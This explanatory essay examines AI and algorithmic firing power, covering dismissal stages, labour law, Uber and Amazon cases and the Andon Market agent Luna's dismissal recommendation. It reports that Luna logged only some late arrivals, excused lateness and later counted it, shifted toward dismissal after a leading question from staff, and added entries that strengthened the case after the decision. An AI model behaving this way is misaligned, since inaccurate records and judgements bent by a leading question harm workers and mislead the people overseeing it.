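# Should AI systems have the power to fire people? The case against and the possible safeguards

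## What firing power is and which parts of it software already holds

Firing power is the authority to end a person's employment, or their paid access to work, against their will. Employers usually exercise it through managers. Over the past two decades, software has taken over some of those managers' tasks, such as drawing up rosters, timing work and ranking staff. Researchers call this algorithmic management. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines it broadly in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as software, with or without artificial intelligence, that automates all or part of the tasks human managers traditionally carried out. "AI manager" is a narrower term for an AI system that directs people at work, for example by assigning shifts, judging conduct or deciding on discipline. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US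 Store* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI manager of Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco, recommended dismissing an employee for lateness, and that staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Whether an AI "fired" that employee depends on which part of the dismissal one has in mind.

### The six stages of a dismissal

A dismissal for conduct or performance has six parts, and different hands can hold each of them.

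1. Writing the rule. Someone sets the standard, for instance that staff must be at the till when their shift begins.
2. Recording conduct. A supervisor, a time clock or a camera registers what each person did.
3. Finding a breach. Someone compares the record with the rule.
4. Judging that dismissal is deserved. This means weighing the breach against the excuse, the worker's past service, the treatment of colleagues who did the same, and milder penalties.
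5. Carrying it out. The worker gets the news, the pay stops and the door code changes.
6. Hearing the challenge. Someone with the authority to stop or reverse the dismissal listens to the worker's side, before it takes effect or afterwards.

An AI can hold any one part of firing power without the others. A time clock only records conduct. A chatbot might draft a firm's staff handbook while human managers do everything else. On a delivery or ride-hailing platform, software may carry out a person's judgement by closing a worker's account. This step, called deactivation, has the effect of a dismissal. Sometimes software makes the judgement and a person tells the worker.

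Software handles the early stages far more often than the late ones. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of algorithmic management: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The broad definition raises these totals considerably, since even a program that allocates work schedules counts. In the European countries, 67% of managers reported tools that monitor workers and only 35% reported tools that evaluate them; in Japan, the figures were 32% and 11%. The United States was the exception, with adoption at about 90% for every type. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward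 good performance and 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance, though a sanction can be much milder than dismissal.

Workers also describe software being used more for recording than for other tasks. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) cites a survey by two European Union agencies in which 75% of participating workers reported constant time tracking.

The data on the judging stage are weaker. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (Gilman, 2025) reported a poll by Resume Builder, a career website. In it, about 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about the people under them, and 64% of that group, or close to four in ten of all managers polled, used it to decide on terminations. A career website's own poll is weak evidence, and "relied on" could cover anything from asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter to following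 its recommendation. In some recorded cases, software both judged and removed the worker. *From Hire to Fire* (Diez) mentions an Amazon delivery driver whose account an automated system closed in 2021 after years of high performance.

### At-will employment and just cause

How much each of these stages matters to the worker depends on the law covering the job. Under at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason. The National Conference of State Legislatures notes that this is the default in every US state except Montana, and that the United States is one of a handful of countries where it predominates. An at-will employer still may not fire someone for an illegal reason, such as race, disability or retaliation for reporting a crime, but the worker has to prove that this was the reason.

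Most other countries, and most American union contracts, require just cause for dismissal, meaning a good reason and a fair procedure. A 1982 convention of the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour standards, requires both. The reason must relate to the worker's capacity or conduct or to the operational needs of the business. Before dismissing a worker for conduct or performance, the employer must give the worker a chance to answer the allegations, unless it could not reasonably be expected to do so. Montana adopted its own version in 1987, after a run of court decisions against employers led them to press for more predictable rules. After a probationary period, the employer needs good cause, and the worker can challenge the dismissal in court or before an arbitrator. Damages are capped at four years' lost wages.

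Suppose an AI manager concludes that a cashier should be fired. In an at-will state, that conclusion can be final. The employer doesn't have to give a reason, so nobody has to check whether the attendance log was right. Under a just-cause standard, the employer must give an adequate reason, listen to the cashier's answer, and perhaps defend the reason again before an outsider who can reject it. The AI's decision alone can therefore end an at-will worker's job, even if it is based on an error that a just-cause process might have caught.

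An at-will cashier loses no legal right when software makes the decision to fire her, since a human boss didn't owe her a good reason either, while a worker with just-cause protection could lose a real hearing if the employer lets software conduct it. But the AI's errors are no less harmful to the at-will worker, and fewer people are in a position to stop them before they affect her. Anyone deciding how reliable the AI has to be should compare the two workers' exposure to its errors, not their legal rights.

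The two regimes are also less distinct than they look. According to the NCSL, courts in 41 states and the District of Columbia recognise implied contracts, which can arise from a handbook or a habit of dismissing only for cause; Thomson Reuters counts 44 states. An AI manager that drafts a disciplinary procedure may therefore commit its employer to following it, unless the handbook carries a clear disclaimer.

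### Three kinds of system

The software comes in three kinds, and one case shows how they differ. A shop assistant whose shift begins at nine clocks in at 9.10, 9.07 and 9.12 within 30 days. She is late the third time because her daughter's school opened late, as she told the shop by text message that morning. The shop has the same rule that, according to Goryachev, the AI manager at Andon Market wrote for its own staff: three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days result in a written warning, and repeated violations after that can lead to termination. She already has a written warning from the spring.

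The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules to counts of time or output, and needs no AI. The program compares each clock-in with nine o'clock, adds up the late ones and reports a breach at three. The rule covers only unexcused lateness, but if a supervisor has to enter excuses by hand and nobody entered the text message, the count stays at three. If the program goes straight from the count to a dismissal letter, the only judgment was made in advance, for every worker, by the person who chose the threshold, who didn't know about the school. The system's great advantage for the assistant is that she can check it. It uses three dates and one threshold, which is the same for everybody, and if the clock runs fast she can show it.

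A statistical score combines lateness with other measures. Suppose punctuality makes up 30% of the score, sales per hour 50% and customer ratings 20%, and the program flags anyone below 70 for dismissal. If the assistant has 60 out of 100 for punctuality, 80 for sales and 90 for ratings, she scores 76 and is not flagged. A colleague who has never been late has 100 for punctuality, but with 50 for sales and 70 for ratings he scores 69 and is flagged. If the assistant then moves to quiet weekday mornings and her sales figure falls to 65, her score drops to 68.5 and she is flagged too, though her lateness has not changed.

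In working systems, a program commonly estimates the weights from past data, and there may be hundreds. The score can pick up patterns that a rule would miss, and a good worker doesn't fail over twelve minutes. But nobody can tell the assistant which rule she broke, because she fell below the line on a score that combines several measures, some of them outside her control. In the OECD's survey, 27% of managers who use algorithmic management tools said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who would answer for a wrong one.

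The newest kind is the language-model agent, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) with tools, memory and a goal, which can act as well as answer. Given access to the shop's systems, an agent can open the attendance log, find the text message, look up the policy, and conclude that the third late arrival was excused and only two count. It can also write to the assistant and ask what happened. This ability to investigate, which fixed rules lack, is the best argument for giving software any part in the judging stage.

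A single agent can also handle every stage. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at a café run by Andon Labs advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers, although workers at the company's San Francisco shop are formally employees of Andon Labs. According to SUCCESS, the agent at that shop reviewed security-camera footage, found an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, and updated the staff handbook. The same system recorded the conduct and then wrote the rule, as some human managers do.

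The agent's flexibility makes it less consistent. The assistant cannot recompute the agent's conclusion as she could recompute a count, and a differently worded text message might have led to a different conclusion. She also cannot assume that the agent will apply its own rule from one month to the next, since the agent at Andon Market lost track of its lateness policy for months.

### What losing a job costs

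How much care a dismissal calls for depends on what it does to the person. Economists have measured this best for displacement, the loss of a long-held job when an employer shrinks or closes. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the model for later studies, found long-term losses averaging 25% of earnings a year. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's wage records from 1974 to 1986 to compare 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986, after six or more years there, with 14,028 who stayed. They estimated what each leaver would have earned without the job loss. Six years later, those who had left in a mass layoff, from a firm that had shrunk by more than 30%, were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, and their earnings had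 hardly recovered after the third year.

Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was a hard place to lose a job, and later studies give a range of estimates. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and as much as 15% six years later. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had been in their job for at least three years and lost it when an employer with at least 50 staff cut employment by 30% or more. Over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, the losses added up to 1.4 years of previous earnings for men who lost their job when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For a man who had earned $40,000 a year, that is $56,000 at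 the lower rate of unemployment and $112,000 at the higher one.

Lost pay is only part of the harm of losing a job. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men to death records for 1980 to 2006 and found higher mortality among displaced workers. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that displaced workers' children are more likely to repeat a school year, and that displaced workers with chronic illnesses see a doctor less often. It also cites a Canadian study in which children whose fathers had lost a job earned 9% less as young adults than their peers.

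These studies cover mass layoffs, not dismissals for things like lateness. The researchers chose mass layoffs because an employer that dismisses a few people may be picking those whose earnings would have fallen anyway, whereas one that closes a plant is not. That choice makes the estimates more credible, but it leaves out the dismissals an AI manager would be making. The closest available figure comes from workers in the Pennsylvania data who left firms that were not shrinking much. Their earnings fell by about half as much and recovered within three to five years, but Jacobson and colleagues could not separate quits from discharges, and people who leave for a better job would pull the average loss down. A dismissal for conduct may also look worse to the next employer than a plant closure does. But a shop assistant with six months in the job has less to lose than a steelworker with ten years,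 and Davis and von Wachter themselves say that many job losses, perhaps most, bring little financial hardship. The harm from a wrongful dismissal might therefore range from a difficult month to the loss of more than two years' pay, and whoever approves it, human or machine, will seldom know how severe it will be.

An employer, legislator, union or worker faced with an AI manager has to decide whether it should have firing power at all and, if so, which of the six stages it may hold, for which workers, and who can stop it.

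## Finding out who really makes the decision

Employers that use software in dismissals can usually name a person who approved them. Andon Labs had its staff review the AI manager's recommendation, and Uber told a Dutch court about a team of fraud analysts in Kraków. But the person who approved a dismissal may have clicked through dozens of cases without weighing each one. Whether they weighed the case determines whether they were in a position to notice a mistake and, in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which legal rules apply to the dismissal.

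### A test of real human involvement

The EDPS (2025), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, considers human oversight meaningful only if it actively improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft tool from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is meant to help organisations work out when a person's role in an automated decision meets a similar standard. An employer, a union or a worker can check whether human oversight of a dismissal was meaningful by asking five questions about whoever approved it.

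1. Did this person see the evidence? A reviewer whose screen shows "score 68.5, below threshold" can check nothing. For the shop assistant who came in late, the reviewer would need the three clock-in times and the text message about the school. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final Dutch guidance of July 2025 expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.
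2. Was there enough time? Divide the hours by the cases. Someone who handles 60 proposed dismissals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is too short to telephone the worker and hear an answer.
3. Was the person competent to judge? That takes knowledge of the job, of the rule and of what the software cannot record, such as a broken lift or a locked gate.
4. Could the person refuse? This means having the authority, having some practical way to stop the process, and not paying for it afterwards in one's own performance review.
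5. Has the person ever refused? Ask for the number of proposals and the number turned down.

The record of refusals is the first thing to ask for, because it can only come from practice, while an employer can write good answers to the first four questions into a policy. Suppose a reviewer has approved all 200 proposed dismissals. If those cases are typical, the true refusal rate is very probably below 1.5%. The count alone cannot show whether the software is almost never wrong or the reviewer is approving its mistakes. People tend to follow a machine's recommendation even against their own evidence, a habit known as automation bias, so an unbroken run of approvals is a reason to reopen some of the files.

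A small firm may have no record of past decisions to examine. Andon Labs' staff approved the dismissal at Andon Market, but one approval is weak evidence about whether they would have refused a bad recommendation.

The timing of human review also matters. The EDPS treats the period before a system's output takes effect as the critical one, because a person can still prevent the harm. Someone who first looks at the case after the account has closed and the pay has stopped is hearing an appeal against a decision the software has already made.

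### The dismissal that nobody decided

Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, was eight months into a three-year contract when his key card stopped working. BusinessCloud's *I was fired by a machine and my bosses couldn’t stop it* (2018) reports that a security guard let him in and his manager promised to order a new card, but he then found he had been logged out of his work system. More accounts closed over the following days, and security eventually escorted him from the building, although his managers wanted him to stay.

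It took about three weeks to reinstate Diallo. By Diallo's account, his previous manager, who was leaving after a takeover, had not renewed his contract in the company's new personnel system. The system treated the missing renewal as a dismissal and issued orders to disable his card, close his accounts and alert security, each order triggering the next.

Diallo's managers had the evidence and competence to judge his case, and they knew within days that something was wrong. Despite their formal authority, they couldn't stop the dismissal because nobody had built a way to interrupt the process once it had begun. The software fired him although no one at the company had decided that he should go. Slashdot's *The Man Who Was Fired By a Machine* quotes Diallo's conclusion that "there needs to be a way for humans to take over".

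The story comes from his blog post, and he did not name the employer, so the employer has never given its side. But the system he describes was ordinary office automation with no AI in it, and the fault is easy to test for. Before such a system goes live, the employer can enter a fictitious dismissal and ask a line manager to try to stop it halfway.

### Amazon's warehouses and delivery drivers

Amazon has given two accounts of who fired workers at its Baltimore warehouse. The first is in a letter of 4 September 2018 from a company attorney to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears charges of unfair labour practices. According to CBS News, citing The Verge, the documents show that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce. Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment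 center employees in a year over productivity* quotes the letter's description of a system that tracks each worker's rate and automatically generates warnings. According to the letter, the system fired workers after several warnings.

When the letter became public in 2019, Amazon rejected that reading. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* quotes the company's statement: "It is absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system." Amazon added that it coaches people who fall short. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees had "turned over" for productivity reasons, and said that terminations had fallen over the previous two years, both in Baltimore and across North America.

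The accusation each statement answered helps to explain the difference. The attorney was answering a charge brought on behalf of a dismissed worker. Automation is a good defence in such a case, because a supervisor who had no part in a dismissal cannot have used it to retaliate. In the newspapers, the employer was accused of automating dismissals. An employer's account of who decides may therefore depend on what it is accused of, which is a good reason to ask for records.

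KUOW reported that managers could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them, which matters more than either statement. So Baltimore had a human check at the warning stage, by people who could hear the worker and had the authority to refuse. Whether that check was worth anything depends on how often managers used it. If they cancelled one warning in five, they shared in the decision, but if they cancelled one in a thousand, the software was making it. The reports don't give the cancellation rate.

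The rules on warehouse quotas have since changed. In 2021 Amazon announced that it would average "time off task", its measure of pauses in work, over a longer period. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and has barred quotas that prevent workers from taking legally required breaks. These changes improve the standards workers are held to and how their work is measured, but an employer can follow all of them and still let software decide whom to fire.

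Drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels in their own cars as independent contractors, had less contact with a human decision-maker. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) collected accounts from contractors who said algorithms had ended their work by email when they had done nothing wrong. Ars Technica's *Amazon is using algorithms with little human intervention to fire Flex workers* (2021) lists locked gates, bad weather and poor selfies among the reasons drivers gave. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran, lost standing for missing early-morning deliveries at an apartment complex where the gates were locked and the office was shut. He appealed unsuccessfully. Newshub's *Amazon drivers fired by automated emails as algorithm makes judgement calls* (2021) describes another driver who asked what she had done and never received a specific example. She fell behind financially,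 and her car was repossessed two days after Christmas.

Amazon told Bloomberg that such complaints were anecdotal and that it investigates every appeal. The drivers' stories are a small, self-selected sample of a very large workforce, and they cannot show how often the software was wrong. But they are relevant to the question about evidence. The delivery record correctly showed that Normandin had missed his deliveries. His whole defence was the locked gate, so a reviewer who looked only at the record would have confirmed the mistake.

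### Article 22 and the Uber and Ola rulings

Under American at-will employment, an employer generally doesn't have to answer these five questions. European law requires answers in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A decision is solely automated if no human took a meaningful part in it. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people have the right to human intervention, to give their side and to challenge the outcome.

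The article therefore gives an employer a strong reason to put a person between the software and the dismissal, but a weaker reason to give that person a real part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this problem on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process as Uber presented it. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts and circumstances beyond the software's output. As described, this process meets most of the test's requirements, and a lower court had accepted it in 2021.

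The appeal court did not accept it for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver and then decided, on the strength of the conversation, whether to close the account. Without such evidence, the manual investigations in Kraków looked like little more than "a purely symbolic act". (WageIndicator's summary ends with the opposite conclusion, that humans were meaningfully involved in every case. It resembles the 2021 judgment, and both BDK Advokati and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* report that the court rejected Uber's claim.)

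The result was different for the fourth driver. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

It makes sense to look for an interview with the worker, because it leaves a record and gives the reviewer evidence that the software lacks. But accepting it as proof of a human decision is fairly generous to the employer, since an interviewer with no power to change the result could have held the same conversation. A union negotiating over such a process should ask for the interview and for the number of interviewed workers who kept their jobs.

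In 2021 a court in Amsterdam found that software used by Ola, another ride-hailing company, had made deductions from drivers' earnings with no person involved. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. Unlike in the Uber case, the judges had no claimed review to assess. WageIndicator records that by the time of the appeal, also decided on 4 April 2023, the drivers' requests also covered a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the appeal court largely granted the requests for information in the three Uber and Ola cases it decided that day.

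Getting the information took longer. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for its conduct from 2018 to 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems closed accounts temporarily when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that worked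 on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes this. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the company as saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that no one permanently lost an account on that ground without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and there was no final ruling as of October 2026. The fine may well be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

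If the decision stands, its treatment of temporary suspensions will matter most to other employers. The Dutch authority counted the suspension itself as an automated decision with serious effects, because a driver whose account is blocked earns nothing through Uber in the meantime. Many would consider it cautious to let software suspend a worker at once and have a person decide about dismissal later, but on that view a person also has to review the suspension before it takes effect, or the worker has to be suspended on full pay.

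### When a score is already the decision

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a software supplier score the staff and one of its own managers sign the dismissals. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely blocked this approach in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the lender, not the agency, made the decisions.

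The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had produced the score.

The judgment concerned credit, and later courts will have to settle how strongly a manager must rely on a score before the same reasoning covers a dismissal. But the parallel is close. The colleague in our example scored 69 against a threshold of 70. If his manager dismisses nearly everyone below 70 and hardly anyone above it, the score determines who is dismissed. The refusal count in the five-question test measures this reliance, since a manager who never departs from the score relies on it about as strongly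 as anyone could.

### Changes to the rules in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to PPC Land, the article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, rather than being framed as an individual right. It would also state that a company may decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. Employers that say they need automated dismissal to run their contracts currently have to explain why a manager couldn't do the job. The proposal would largely remove the need for that explanation, making the contract exception much easier to use. PPC Land still described the provision as a proposal in August 2026. Whether or not it is adopted, delivery and ride-hailing platforms will face separate, stricter rules under the EU's Platform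 Work Directive.

The UK, which kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, has already gone further by replacing Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Software alone may now make most significant decisions about people, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership. But the employer must tell the worker about the decision and let her give her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much of this protection comes after the decision, when a dismissed worker may already have lost her pay. Ordinary unfair-dismissal law still applies to employees who qualify for it.

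The test of human involvement remains useful in Britain because the Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that definition must also consider how far profiling produced the result. An employer whose managers only sign off on a system's decisions therefore owes its workers the new safeguards. In either jurisdiction, the worker has to know she can ask. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention.

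### How often managers let AI decide

Court cases cannot show how common any of this is. The most widely quoted figure, that four in ten managers use AI for terminations, comes from Resume Builder's online poll of 1,342 American managers in July 2025. The company also reported that about one in five managers who use AI to manage people often let it make final decisions without human input.

A random sample of that size would give results accurate to within about three percentage points, but an online panel isn't a random sample, and adding respondents doesn't correct for the kind of people who join panels. The question about final decisions also covered every kind of decision about staff, from training to pay, so the result doesn't show that one in five managers lets AI choose whom to dismiss. Managers were also describing their own conduct, and the Baltimore case gives some reason to doubt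 such descriptions. The poll is decent evidence that some managers hand over decisions, but it can't be used to estimate how many dismissals software decides.

The OECD's survey is more reliable, and its figure for tools that sanction poor performance is far lower, at 14%. But that figure covers which tools firms have, and a firm can have such a tool and still leave every dismissal to a manager who reads the file. Neither survey had managers report whether software had recommended their most recent dismissal, what other evidence they looked at, or whether they had ever rejected such a recommendation.

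## Testing how an AI manager judges a dismissal

Anyone who reviews a proposed dismissal starts from the software's account of the case, which makes a bad first judgement hard to correct. The dismissal at Andon Market shows in unusual detail how a language-model agent reached such a judgement. Andon Labs described the dismissal in a blog post on 14 August 2026, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", and several news reports quote the shop's logs.

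### What happened at Andon Market

Luna, the Andon Labs agent that runs the shop, uses Anthropic's Claude models and takes instructions from the company's staff, whom it addresses as the Board. Thirteen days after the shop opened, a post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, said that Luna could "technically" fire people but "wouldn't do it lightly", and would first work with anyone who performed badly.

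The agent wrote its staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article from The Decoder dates the handbook to six days before the hiring. The handbook contained the lateness rule from the shop assistant's case. Mint reports that each penalty was optional and that repeated lateness after a warning could mean reduced hours instead of termination.

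Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian magazine article, reports that the handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to store older documents and look them up when they become relevant. A document it never looks up has no influence on what it does. Andon Labs had a program that checked for broken rules, but according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it compared Luna's behaviour with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the agent. Luna had written the handbook itself, so the program probably would not have flagged a breach of it.

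The employee came in late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one Sunday opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. TechFeed reports that Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. In logs quoted by Mint, the employee once expected to arrive at 10.45, and Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the shop would open whenever the employee got there. The employee arrived at 11.08.

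Replies like that one weaken the case for dismissal. The handbook's rule covered only unexcused lateness, and an employee whose manager answers "no problem at all" could reasonably think the manager had excused it. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a clearly stated policy warranted the firing, but that doesn't address what Luna had told the employee in the meantime. Under at-will employment, nobody has to decide whether Luna had excused the lateness, though an arbitrator applying just cause would probably want to.

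Staff at Andon Labs finally raised the matter. They asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. According to TechFeed, they also asked it to search for the grounds for dismissal, which would have revealed the outcome they had in mind. Luna found the attendance rule and recommended a documented verbal warning, which is milder than the written warning in the rule. It advised against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", but added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting".

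A staff member then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. According to Profile, the staff member also said that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the employee's shifts, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was the right place for him. Petersson later admitted that this was a leading question. Luna reviewed the record, listed lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended parting ways. TechFeed reports that Luna also presented a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

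The humans therefore chose the harsher of two options. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. Such a review could catch a glaring mistake. But the company had hinted at the recommendation before approving it, so its approval is poor evidence that Luna's judgement was sound.

The employee worked at least one more shift after the approval. During that shift he messaged that he was heading out, and a camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna told him to come back, then noted for the Board that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". Leaving the shop may well have been serious misconduct, but entries added after a decision can make the case for dismissal look stronger than it was when the decision was made. Anyone reviewing a dismissal should therefore check the date of each entry.

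### Where the accounts conflict

Reports differ on which model recommended the dismissal. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs' post on X, which NDTV reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8, and the company is in the best position to know. Luna may have run on each model in different months, since by July it was running on a third, Claude Fable 5. If so, one model may have excused the early lateness and another, also under the name Luna, may have recommended dismissal for it.

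The disagreement about warnings matters more, because the handbook allowed termination only after a warning. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both say Luna gave the employee progressively stronger warnings and extra training over several months. The logs contradict this, at least for formal warnings, because Luna's own first assessment found no formal step on file. The logs are evidence that people at Andon Labs spoke to the employee outside Luna's systems. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the staff member told Luna the employee had already received warnings, and TechFeed reports that these included a written one.

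Luna had only a colleague's statement, and no document, for the fact that turned a verbal warning into a dismissal. It also had no record of what the employee said in those conversations, including any defence he offered. A careful human manager new to the case would have asked for the warning letter and its date.

Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from the employer. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the shop a marketing tool for the start-up behind it, and TIME's exclusive, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), appeared on the same day as the company's own post. The fired employee did not answer a request for comment. But Andon Labs also released material that makes its product look forgetful and its staff rather pushy, which a pure publicity exercise would have left out. The Star's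 *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's description of the firing as "a single event" in which staff had to remind Luna to act.

Second-hand accounts of the case are less reliable. The OECD's incident monitor covers it in an entry with an AI-generated summary, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). The entry's headline links the case to the shop's financial losses, although nothing suggests that the firing caused them. NDTV reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 after five months.

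### The replay on seven models

To find out whether Luna's recommendation was a quirk of one model, Andon Labs gave the same case to seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal in all three runs and that GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. The other two presumably varied between runs. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After a user of X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not have fired the employee, the company tested that model too and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

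Three runs are too few to distinguish a model that always recommends dismissal from one that does so two times in three, because the second would still recommend it in all three runs about 30% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 37% would do so about one time in 20. The four unanimous models are stronger evidence together, since four models that each had a rate of two in three would all be unanimous less than 1% of the time. The company's claim that most models would have done the same is therefore reasonable for this case, but the differences between individual models are much less certain.

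The bigger problem is that all 21 runs concerned one employee, and more runs of the same case would not fix that. Lateness is also among the easiest grounds for dismissal to judge, because a clock records it. The results don't show how the same models would treat a worker whose sales had fallen, or two colleagues who each accused the other of bullying. Petersson has warned that models are becoming more ruthless. The link between capability and dismissal is consistent with this, but a test of seven models on one employee can't establish a trend.

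The meaning of the results also depends on exactly what the models received. If the replay included the staff member's leading question, it measured how models respond to a manager who wants to dismiss someone. In that case, GPT-4o's low rate is surprising, because critics had faulted that model for agreeing too readily with its users, which should have led it to recommend dismissal more often than the others. Its answers may have been lenient towards the employee instead, or the test may have used different wording.

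The replay has no answer key either. It measured whether models agree with one another, and they could all be wrong. An employer can avoid this problem by writing cases in which the facts settle the answer. One such case could use the shop assistant whose daughter's school opened late. If the file includes her text message, she has two unexcused late arrivals and the attendance rule does not apply. If the message is left out, she has three, on top of a written warning from the spring, and the employer may discipline her. A sound AI manager should take no action on the first file and propose some penalty on the second. A model that always recommends dismissal, or always lets people off, will get one of the two files wrong.

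Several dozen such pairs, covering different grounds and excuses, would show an employer how often the AI wrongly dismisses a worker and how often it wrongly keeps one. The employer should keep the two rates separate, since a wrongful dismissal can cost the worker months of pay, while a wrongful reprieve usually leads to a few more late openings. The employer should also give the files to some of its own managers. Petersson believes that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. He may be right, but no human managers took part in the replay, and firing the employee sooner would not necessarily have shown better judgment.

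### Forgotten rules and uneven enforcement

Luna recorded only about a third of the employee's late arrivals. The problem extended to other employees. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labour law.

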